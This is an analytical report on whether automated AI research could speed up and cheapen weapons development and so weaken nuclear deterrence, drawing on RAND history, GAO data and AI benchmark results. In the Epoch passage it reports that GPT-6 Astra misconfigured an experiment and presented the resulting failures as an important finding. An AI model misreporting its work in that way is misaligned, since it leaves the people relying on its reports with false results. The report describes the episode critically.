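# Automated AI research and strategic stability: weapons development, missile defence and arms races

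## What strategic stability and automated research mean

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for more or better weapons. It depends on both politics and technology. A missile accurate enough to hit a silo, or a sensor good enough to find a submarine, can change what a government is willing to do in a confrontation. In automated research, AI systems do work that scientists and engineers used to do. If this produces new weapons sooner or more cheaply, or gives them to one country well before another, it could weaken the conditions that have kept nuclear states from attacking each other. Analysts disagree about whether it will, and much of their disagreement goes back to ideas about deterrence from the 1950s.

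### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, either because the action would fail or because it would bring them too much harm. Nuclear states rely mostly on the second, by threatening a devastating attack in return. That threat works only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive the opponent's attack.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, argued this point against the common opinion that a few hydrogen bombs on each side made war unthinkable. Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence means "being able to strike back in spite of" an attack. One journalist had claimed that ten old bombers with ten bombs would deter a rival with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten planes were kept at ten separate sites, under very strong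 shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles a force must clear to provide one. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. An attacker can try to make any of these steps harder. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave a shorter modern list of an attacker's options on the podcast 80,000 Hours: destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut the communications that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever survives.

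Most large nuclear powers spread their weapons across several kinds of force. The United States has a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, and show what the country had deployed in September 2022 under its last arms treaty with Russia.

The land-based part consisted of 396 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, with one warhead each. Rivals know where the silos are, but the missiles could survive an attack because the silos are hard enough that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and because the missiles can launch quickly on warning. Hardness offers less protection than it once did. Christopher Chyba, a Princeton physicist and international security researcher, considered modern warheads accurate enough that a first strike could plausibly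 destroy most silos. Russia and China have responded by putting some of their missiles on trucks, which have little or no armour and survive by moving and hiding. The United States never did the same because Americans would not have accepted nuclear missiles on their roads.

Submarines carried 981 of the 1,420 American warheads, about seven in ten, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so a searcher must rely mainly on low-frequency sound in a noisy ocean, and the boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other under water. An attacker would also have to find every boat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lalwani's co-author, pointed out on 80,000 Hours that one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single escape would probably deny the attacker any meaningful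 victory.

The treaty counted each of the 43 deployed bombers as one warhead, though each can carry up to 20 weapons. Bombers are easy targets on the ground. They survive by scattering to other airfields or taking off before the attack lands, so they depend on warning more than any other part of the triad.

According to an earlier primer by the Congressional Research Service (2021), the United States got three kinds of force largely because each military service wanted a nuclear role, and analysts worked out the strategic case for them in the 1960s and 1970s. That case is still good, because an attacker would have to solve several unrelated problems at once.

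### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability, and one can improve while the other worsens. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) defines it to cover mistakes as well as deliberate attacks, so a false alarm that leads to a launch is also a failure of crisis stability. Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build up forces in response to a rival.

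Dummy missile trucks, for example, can improve crisis stability but harm arms race stability. If a country that fears for its mobile missiles puts decoys on the roads, a first strike becomes harder because an attacker must either hit the decoys too or learn to tell them apart. But the rival can no longer count the real missiles with confidence. Chyba notes that this makes arms control more difficult, and that states tend to assume the worst about a rival's progress when they cannot see it. They then have a reason to build more weapons.

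The effect of a technology also depends on where a state puts it. During the Cold War, both superpowers learned to fit several warheads to one missile and aim each at a different target. Such a missile is a tempting target in a silo, because an attacker can hope to destroy many warheads by using one or two. Putting it in a submarine that nobody can find removes that temptation, though a rival may still worry about the larger attack it makes possible. The effect also depends on the opponent. American missile defence might discourage an attack by North Korea, which has few long-range missiles, but China might see it as a way to intercept the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike.

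### AI in weapons and AI in research

Most of the literature on AI and nuclear war concerns AI inside weapons, warning systems or nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reviews that debate. The best-known case in the debate is from 1983, when an ordinary computer error led a Soviet warning system to report an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The fear is that an officer who had learned to trust an AI system would have passed the alarm on.

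The Soviet Union also built a partly automatic launch system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil; if they found one and the link to the leadership had failed, the system handed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. The paper also reports survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, which found some evidence, not consistent across tests, that people take a nuclear threat more seriously when it is backed by an automated system.

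AI can help develop a weapon that has no AI on board. For example, an AI system might help design a missile's guidance, materials and production line. This report covers two kinds of automated research. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. In automated military research, AI systems do the design, analysis, software and management work of weapons development. The report also covers how progress in AI research contributes to military research.

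Automated AI research matters for weapons development because AI models' abilities are general. A model that writes better code and reasons better about mathematics can also write simulation software, go through test data and look for faults in a design. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, observes that large gains in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to come at the same time, so the group that first reaches one threshold may well be first to reach many. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) relies on the same pattern. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects one engineer to do the work of many by handing AI agents nearly everything except experiments and in-person meetings, but grants that AI is much less mature in electrical and mechanical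 engineering than in software. If the pattern holds, a country whose laboratories automate AI research will get better models sooner, and its weapons designers will get better help from them.

But they get it only if they can use the models. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that the American defence establishment had little ability to apply the most powerful models to many of its most important needs. They blamed slow procurement and a shortage of suitable computing infrastructure.

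The same authors illustrate how automation could lower the cost of an idea. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a new way to break a code. Their salaries come to about $1.4 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising approach in that time. An AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each machine attempt then costs several million times less than a human one, so the machine is the better buy even if each of its ideas is a million times less likely to work. This advantage depends on answers being cheap to check, as they are for algorithms. It is smaller for a new missile, which has to be flown before anyone can be sure it works.

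Horowitz expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with automation the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. If faster military research damaged that confidence, a frightened government might automate more of its nuclear warning and launch procedures.

### Time to adapt

In the early 1950s American retaliation depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command. A Soviet attack would also have come by bomber, and as late as 1959 American planners counted on about two hours' warning. ICBMs threatened to eliminate nearly all of that warning time.

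At RAND, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) described crisis instability before the term was in common use and years before the missiles existed. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, they wrote that bomber bases would have at most three minutes' warning, and that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 percent of the bombers. They warned that such a force would make both sides "trigger happy", because striking first would be the only defence either had. They proposed putting the bombers in blast shelters. Early ICBMs would miss by two or three miles, which would do little to protect planes in the open but would greatly improve the odds for sheltered ones. They estimated that even a salvo of 300 missiles would destroy only about 30 percent of a sheltered medium-bomber force.

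The US government kept its own forecast, a "timetable" of how the military balance with the Soviet Union would change. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records President Eisenhower saying that everything relied on it. The council heard that one period in the timetable might finish closer to the end of 1958 than 1960, because Soviet means of delivery had improved faster than expected. It ordered a review of the timetable and a briefing on how vulnerable the bombers were.

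American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might begin deploying ICBMs in about 1959 and have 500 two years later, although a revised estimate moved the dates for reaching 100 and 500 missiles back by about a year. Speaking for a panel of the president's science advisers, McMillan said in *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower* that about 40 bombers would be lost for each minute of indecision once an attack began. McMillan argued that a force so dependent on quick reactions gave both sides a reason to act hastily.

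The panel wanted shelters, dispersal and more missiles in protected positions. A Soviet planner who needed five missiles to be sure of destroying an unprotected group of aircraft would need almost 200 if the aircraft were in strong shelters. Under existing plans, nine submarines would carry 144 Polaris missiles by early 1964. The half at sea, about 70 missiles, would survive even the heavier of the two attacks that the panel considered.

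So RAND's warning came about five years before the earliest date at which the United States expected Soviet ICBMs, and about ten years before the planned submarine fleet. The United States acted rather slowly in that time, and McMillan was still asking for shelters five years after RAND had shown their value. If the Soviet Union had fielded several hundred ICBMs in 1956, the United States would have had no shelters for its bombers, no radar to warn of missiles and no Polaris submarines.

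Automated research puts that margin in question. Defence planning, as Generous and colleagues describe it, relies on a country's weapons development keeping pace with the science its opponents can draw on. They expect AI to speed up science while weapons programmes go on as before. Construction of the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

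Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Planners might have expected it to reach that point only fifty years after the class left service. The arithmetic is right, but the tenfold rate is an assumption and the calculation covers only knowledge. A navy that knows how to find submarines must still build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. Pruet and colleagues also report that experts disagree widely about how AI will affect the pace of science. Microsoft aims to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two well-known sceptics, warn that AI could slow science down by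 helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories.

Rivals may also notice advances later. Chyba points out that even a barely credible missile defence needs flight tests, which other powers can watch, whereas a government's advances in AI can stay hidden until it uses them. American planners in the 1950s had estimates of the Soviet missile force to debate, but planners would have much less evidence about a design programme inside a data centre.

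Faster research does not necessarily favour the attacker, since the defender can use it too. Winter-Levy expects the two sides to keep countering each other's advances for a long time, with submarines, for instance, becoming harder to find as sensors improve. That assumes both sides have time to respond, and Lalwani conceded on 80,000 Hours that a very rapid jump in AI could change the calculation. The situation is dangerous when one country's research speeds up and its rival's does not, or when a new threat can be developed on a computer in months but countering it requires building ships, which takes longer.

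## How automated research could make weapons cheaper to develop

Much of the money in a weapons programme pays for desk work. Engineers write software, draw parts and run simulations, while other staff negotiate contracts, keep security records and manage the schedule. AI could make weapons cheaper by taking over this work, and progress in AI research gives weapons makers models that can do more of it. The savings depend on how much of a weapon's cost is desk work.

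Pimpale claims that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware to about a tenth of what it is now. AI is already speeding up parts of AI research and engineering, but a tenfold reduction is much harder to defend because materials, tests and factory labour make up a large part of the cost.

### From AI research to weapons design

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them on large numbers of computers, and analysing the results. AI systems can help at every stage, most of all with writing code. They can also help researchers choose between ideas. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

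Each improvement in AI gives researchers a better tool for making the next one. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a flywheel in which the country with the stronger AI can improve it faster, so its lead may grow. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months and thought it could easily reverse. The leading laboratories have stayed close to each other, and Pimpale suspects this is largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. Governments might stop this once they treat AI as a matter of national security. Chan and colleagues note that a shortage of computing power could slow the flywheel, since automated researchers still need computers to run their experiments.

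A weapons maker could use a better model for several kinds of work, of which software is the most mature. A missile or satellite needs code for guidance, communications and handling faults, and its makers write much more code to simulate and test it. Electronics comes next, and Pimpale reports that AI laboratories are already training models in electrical engineering, which would speed up the design of circuit boards, chips and wiring.

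Engineers do much of this work in graphical design programs, so a model that helps them has to use those programs too. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

Mechanical design is further behind. Pimpale found that models had poor vision and often made mistakes in physical reasoning. Pimpale blamed the training data, since people seldom write down how everyday objects behave, and expects models would improve rapidly if AI companies paid for better data. The models could then do most computer-aided design (CAD) and send finished drawings to machinists or 3D printers.

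The available tests suggest that models are weak at this kind of work but improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete online freelance projects from start to finish, including CAD, architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). These rates are averages over many kinds of project, so the rate for CAD alone could be higher or lower.

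The research firm SemiAnalysis built a harder test, GDPx, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. The tasks cover eleven fields, including hardware design, chip design and materials science. In the first results, published in early November, the best model scored 12 percent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). SemiAnalysis wanted the test to be difficult for the best models, so the low score partly reflects its choice of tasks. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

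Weapons makers also have to document how they built and tested each part, and protect secrets. Pimpale considers nearly all of this compliance work suitable for automation, and therefore expects larger savings in defence than in commercial aerospace. Staff need security clearances, which shrinks the pool of workers and raises wages, whereas a government could clear an AI system once and then run as many copies as it liked. That may be too optimistic. Security rules usually limit each person to the secrets they need, and a government might be reluctant to let one model work on many secret programmes, because a rival who compromised it could learn about all of them.

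The last kind of work is project management. In a large programme, teams often do not know what other teams have learned. Models are good at writing documentation and summarising results, and Pimpale thinks they could eventually pass knowledge to each other directly. This would save managers' time and might prevent expensive mistakes, such as two teams designing parts that do not fit together.

### How much of AI research is automated

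Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's average engineer was producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Claude, Anthropic's own model, was then writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, Fortune (2026) reported. By September the share had passed 90 percent, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to a company filing covered by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50 percent for the share of Google's new code written by AI.

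The eightfold and 45-fold figures have different baselines, so they do not show that output rose more than fivefold over the summer. Nor does 45 times as much code mean 45 times as much progress, because a model may write a long program where an engineer would have written a short one, and researchers also have to decide what to build. Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in September, the month in which Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

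Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, helps to explain the gap. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the job takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time. If writing code took 60 percent of a project and became ten times faster, the project would still take 46 percent as long as before, or 40 percent if the code appeared instantly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where progress came to depend on how fast people could review code as Claude wrote more of it.

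Asking researchers how much faster they work does not settle the matter either. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cautions that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. A weapons programme could therefore benefit from much better models while people still lead most AI research.

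Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to give a fuller picture. These include how many researchers a company employs, how they divide their time, and the share of research spending that goes on computing. Another measures progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same score. This measure matters more for weapons development than the share of code, because weapons designers benefit only if the models get better.

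Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

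GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in an experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A similar mistake in a missile programme could lead engineers to redesign a sound component because the test was badly set up.

Epoch later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. AI can still take over individual tasks. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

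### When many cheap attempts beat a few good ones

Besides replacing staff, AI could change which research projects are worth trying. Generous and colleagues showed with their six mathematicians that this depends on answers being easy to check. When they are, a country can try an enormous number of ideas even if nearly all of them fail, because it needs only one to work.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected cost is easy to work out:

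expected cost per success = cost per try ÷ chance of success per try

If a team of experts spends $1 million on each attempt and has a 1 in 100 chance of success, it should expect to spend $100 million to succeed once. If an AI system produces attempts for 30 cents each, about what Generous and colleagues estimate, and only one in a million works, the expected cost is $300,000. That is far less, even though each attempt is ten thousand times less likely to succeed. A million attempts would all fail about 37 percent of the time. Three million would cost $900,000 and produce at least one success about 95 percent of the time.

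These figures leave out the cost of checking answers, and the AI system has a million to check while the experts have a hundred. With these numbers, the AI system loses its cost advantage once a check costs more than about $100. If each check were a $10,000 laboratory test, the expected cost would be $101 million for the experts and about $10 billion for the AI system.

Some military problems are well within that limit. A code-breaker can test a method by trying to decrypt a message, and AI systems found weaknesses in real cryptography in 2026. A programmer can test an attack on software by running it against a copy. Planners can score a maintenance schedule or a supply route on a computer, and a simulator can check much of a circuit's behaviour. Pruet and colleagues go further, and conclude from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem for which success can be measured,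 given enough computing power and data. They are generalising from experience, and some problems may need more computing power or data than anyone has.

Generous and colleagues add two examples that seem less clear-cut. The first is designing shaped charges, which are explosives formed to concentrate their force. A computer can rank the designs, but engineers would still want to test the best ones. The second is finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles. Researchers can score a method in seconds against recordings for which they already know the answer. However, a navy may have few recordings of the submarines it most wants to find, and a method that works in one part of the ocean may fail in another.

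For problems like these, designers can use a simulation to discard most candidates and test only the rest. Suppose that in the example above a simulation costs almost nothing, keeps one candidate in 10,000 and never discards a good one. That would leave 100 of a million candidates to test. If each laboratory test cost $10,000, the AI search would cost about $1.3 million, compared with $101 million for the experts' search. But if each test were a flight costing $10 million, the AI search would cost about $1 billion and the experts' search about $1.1 billion. The AI system would have almost no advantage, because flights would make up nearly all the cost of both searches.

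Better simulations would let developers search through possible designs at low cost for more types of weapons. Generous and colleagues use weather forecasting as a stand-in for the complex physics simulations that weapons designers rely on. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs up to 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. The researchers would not have expected faster computers alone to achieve that gain until 2045. But designers of a new weapon have far fewer measurements to check their simulation against than weather forecasters, who can compare each forecast with the next day's weather. The simulation is most likely to be wrong about designs unlike any built before.

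Reliability is especially expensive to check. A missile's maker needs 29 successful tests in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it works at least nine times in ten, and about 300 to show that it works at least 99 times in 100. Engineers can reduce these numbers by testing components separately and using what they know of similar missiles, but having more ideas does not reduce them. Some things cannot be fully tested in peacetime, such as how an interceptor would perform against decoys that a rival has kept secret, or how a whole war would unfold.

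The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that a solution exists. A million suggestions from one model may all overlook the same possibilities, and no number of attempts will find a method that is physically impossible. Generous and colleagues admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents could discover together on such problems, and they want the American laboratories to find out by trying.

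Governments will at least be able to afford many attempts. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This also helps countries that are behind, because they can soon buy last year's best performance for much less.

### Could military hardware become ten times cheaper?

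Pimpale begins the estimate by observing that aerospace companies employ many office workers. In 2021, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues published an index of how exposed each industry is to AI. Aerospace manufacturing ranked at the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. This suggests that AI can affect much of the industry's work, but an exposure score does not measure how much money a company would save.

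The accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, are more useful. Pimpale used their financial filings to divide their spending into three parts:

- Research and development took 28 to 48 percent. Most of this pays for engineers and analysis, and the rest for propellant, test facilities and hardware.
- Administration and sales took 21 to 22 percent. This covers finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and finding business, nearly all of which is desk work.
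- Production took 31 to 51 percent. It includes welders, assembly and launch crews, materials and bought-in parts, as well as manufacturing, quality and test engineers.

Pimpale does not say how much of each part is desk work, so the shares used here are assumptions. Suppose a company spends 38 on research, 22 on administration and 40 on production, for a total of 100. If desk work makes up 80 percent of the research, 90 percent of the administration and 30 percent of the production, and AI makes all desk work ten times cheaper, research costs fall to 10.6, administration to 4.2 and production to 29.2. The total falls to about 44.

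This would be a large saving, but far from a tenfold one. Even if a better model made desk work free, the total would still be 38. If people had to check so much of the output that desk work became only four times cheaper, the total would be 53. The split between research, administration and production matters about as much. A company that spent 48 on research, 21 on administration and 31 on production would cut its costs to 40, while one that spent 28, 21 and 51 would cut them to 49. A factory making an established missile probably spends an even larger share on production, so it would save less.

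Reaching tenfold requires the physical costs to fall as well. Cheaper bought-in parts, larger orders and robots could all reduce them. The table adds these one at a time. It assumes that the physical part of production, 28 of the original 100, is half parts and materials and half factory labour, and that administration grows in line with output.

| What changes, added in turn | Cost per unit |
|---|---|
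| Starting point | 100 |
| Desk work becomes ten times cheaper | 44 |
| Bought-in parts and materials become ten times cheaper | 31 |
| The company makes ten times as many units, spreading the cost of research | 22 |
| Robots make factory labour ten times cheaper | 9 |

Pimpale makes a good argument that automated research could make parts cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and qualification tests, and makers sell too few units to spread those costs. But some of the testing is physical, so only part of this cost would fall. If the hardware costs $4,000, and desk work makes up 80 percent of the remaining $96,000 and becomes ten times cheaper, the price falls to about $31,000. If all parts and materials fell by the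 same proportion, the second saving in the table would bring the total to 34 instead of 31. That assumption is generous, because research makes up much less of the price of metal or propellant. Suppliers with few competitors may also keep the savings instead of lowering their prices.

Larger orders are plausible for some weapons. Pimpale has in mind tens of thousands of interceptors and large groups of satellites, which are enough units to spread research costs well. But a rival can also place large orders, with or without better AI. In the example above, a company without AI that made ten times as many units would cut its cost per unit from 100 to 66. At the same scale, a company with AI and cheaper parts, but no robots, would pay 22. That is more than a fourfold fall from 100, but only a threefold advantage over the rival.

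Robots are the least certain of the three. On the assumptions used here, the tenfold forecast depends on progress in robotics, since the cost stays at 22 without it, though Pimpale argues otherwise. Factories already use robots for repetitive work, but welding, assembling and inspecting small numbers of complicated machines is harder to automate, and a company has to buy and install the robots before it saves anything. A twofold or threefold fall in cost by the mid-2030s is therefore easier to believe than a tenfold one, and would still matter where the two sides' costs were already close.

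The calculation may be unfair to Pimpale because it assumes the weapon's design stays the same. If engineering were cheap, a company could look for designs with fewer parts, cheaper materials or simpler assembly, and so reduce its physical costs without robots. Automated search would suit this task because a computer can count parts and estimate machining time for thousands of designs. The company would then have to test the new design, including parts that had already passed in the old one. A manufacturer of 20,000 interceptors could spread the cost of testing over far more units than a navy buying twelve submarines could.

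## How much sooner a new weapon could be in service

AI might halve a missile's design costs without bringing it into service any sooner, because its makers would still have to wait for a test range, a production line and trained crews. Fielding time is more important than cost for strategic stability because a rival can use that time to respond. It runs from the decision to develop a weapon until enough of it is in service to matter.

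American weapons programmes usually take more than a decade. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. Of these, 43 had reached "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. They took 132 months on average. Another 17 had not reached it yet and were expected to take an average of 149 months. Full fielding takes longer. The averages also leave out six programmes that have no date, mostly because their schedules have to be redrawn after long delays.

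### What fills those years

A programme begins when a military service sets out what the weapon must do. Engineers then design it and simulate its performance. This is mostly desk work, but people still have to make the decisions. The US Air Force began full development of Sentinel, its next land-based nuclear missile, in 2020. By January 2026 the programme had written about 18 percent of the software, and the amount of code had barely changed for a year because the team had gone back to working out what the software needed to do. A faster programmer, human or AI, would not have helped much until the team had worked that out.

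Engineers next run ground tests, in which they fire motors on stands and shake and heat components to see what breaks. Several Sentinel parts had problems at this stage, and GAO expects these problems may lead to changes in design and production.

The weapon then has to go through flight tests. The Long Range Standoff weapon (LRSO), a nuclear cruise missile for bombers, made nine test flights in about 15 months. It needed 27 more before operational testing in September 2027, so the test flights would have to be more than twice as frequent. The programme had already lost four months, largely because the old aircraft that support the tests were often not fit to fly.

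Nuclear weapons also need certification. Software accounts for only 1.2 percent of the LRSO's cost, but the missile could be late if its software needs more work to pass nuclear certification.

Contracts and budgets add further delays. The US Army ordered launchers for its third battery of hypersonic missiles six months late because Congress had passed only temporary funding. Factory problems can take longer to fix. The Army and Navy stopped producing the hypersonic missile until it passed a flight test, which created a bottleneck, and instructions for workers at the plant were missing or unclear. The first battery was more than two years late. Some factory delays come from paperwork that AI could probably help with, such as writing clearer instructions.

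Finally, crews have to learn to use the weapon. The Air Force is replacing the helicopters that guard its missile silos, and the new model will reach initial capability at least 14 months late because too few aircraft were available to retrain pilots.

### How much time faster desk work would save

Amdahl's law, which helped to explain why AI research has not sped up as much as coding, applies to a calendar too. Written as a speed-up, with *f* now the share of the programme that becomes *s* times faster, it is:

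speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a 12-year programme consists of 5 years of desk work and 7 years of other work. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, it takes six months and the whole programme takes 7.5 years, a speed-up of 1.6. Unless the other work also gets faster, the speed-up can never exceed 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7. Even if the desk work became 45,000 times faster, the figure Generous and colleagues give for weather simulation, it would take about an hour and the programme would still take about 7 years.

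The result depends heavily on how much of the programme is assumed to be desk work. If desk work takes 3 years, doing it ten times faster would cut the programme to 9.3 years; if it takes 8, the programme would fall to 4.8. Saving four or five years would matter a great deal to a rival, but it is much less than would be saved if the whole programme ran ten times faster.

The formula also assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. In practice stages overlap, and the longest chain of dependent tasks determines when the weapon is ready. If engineers already finish a guidance program six months before the flight that needs it, writing it in a day would not make the weapon ready any sooner. But AI could save more time than the formula implies when a test fails, because engineers have to find the cause and change the design before they can test again, and much of that is desk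 work.

Pimpale accepts that even with infinitely capable AI, weapons research would have to wait for people to run experiments, but still estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could gain a decisive nuclear advantage in two to five years. In the 12-year example, even with desk work ten times faster, the other seven years of work would have to shrink to 4.5 years for the weapon to be finished in five years, or to 1.5 years for it to be finished in two. Pimpale's scenario also requires several new systems at once, including a large missile shield.

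### What could shorten the rest

**Simulation in place of tests.** AI can also speed up weapons simulations, but perhaps not as much as weather forecasts. Generous and colleagues note that speed-ups vary widely between applications. Weapons simulations may be harder to speed up because measurements are scarce and because the physics includes shock waves, cracking and melting. An error in one small spot can make the simulation wrong about whether the weapon works, whereas a weather forecast can be slightly wrong everywhere and still be useful.

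Faster simulation mainly shortens desk work. It shortens the other seven years only if officials accept its results in place of a physical test. Nuclear warheads are the best precedent. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and relies on simulation, non-nuclear experiments and records of old tests. Yet Generous and colleagues give a decade for even modest warhead changes, so the work is still slow without explosive tests.

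Only four of the 48 weapons programmes that GAO checked were testing, or planned to test, a complete digital prototype in a simulated battlefield. The Army decided that a continuously updated digital copy of its hypersonic weapon was not worth building, since it planned only three batteries. Better AI might make such models cheap enough for small programmes, though someone would still have to check them against real hardware.

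The strongest evidence of time saved in flight testing comes from the American nuclear laboratories. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads. Engineers used AI and 3D printing to design, build and test several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026. Sandia Lab News reports that this work would normally take about two years, so the team was nearly five times faster.

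It is hard to tell how much of this came from AI and how much from 3D printing, or whether a real weapon would benefit as much. *US engineers develop Aires Tide flight-test vehicle in five months using AI* (Sampson, 2026) describes a technology demonstrator that was never meant for production, and NNSA (2026) called it a proof of concept. In May, Sandia dropped a half-size version from a balloon. It would have fallen far more slowly than a warhead re-entering from space, so the test could not reproduce the harshest part of a warhead's flight. Williams wants the laboratories to field new weapons quickly, but still measures warhead development in years.

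Simplified tests can also give designers data earlier. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes Atrax, a rocket flight that supported the W93, a planned submarine warhead. Sandia flew it within about 18 months of receiving funding, partly because the test vehicle did not have to resemble the final weapon. This was about two years before the first scheduled test of the W93 itself. Early data can prevent an expensive redesign, but the final weapon still needs flight testing.

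Demonstration missiles can be built quickly for the same reason. *Ursa Major, AFRL Show AM's Role in Future Deterrence* reports the chief executive of Ursa Major, a rocket engine maker, as saying that the company went from contract to a flight-ready missile in eight months. An army would still need to know how reliable the missile was and have a factory to make it.

A government can order production before testing is over, or develop a missile and its warhead at the same time. This saves time if the design works, but otherwise the government may have bought weapons it cannot use. The US Army has almost 10,000 night-vision and display headsets that it will not issue, because it bought them before tests had shown that they met soldiers' needs. AI could reduce this risk by finding more design faults before production starts. It would help less with faults that appear only in use, such as the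 problems soldiers complained about with the headsets' weight and performance in low light.

Sentinel's managers rearranged the work in another way, moving the first five flights to an above-ground launch pad, starting in 2027, so that engineers could learn about the missile without waiting for a silo. The first launch from a silo, planned for March 2028, has slipped to mid-2030.

**Looser procurement rules.** The Pentagon has a faster route, with less paperwork, for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered it between 2018 and 2025 with several technologies that were not ready. New engines for the B-52 bomber, developed through this route, will take 14 years in all to provide an initial capability. The route saved time when the technology already worked, as with the F-15EX fighter, which reached full production within five years.

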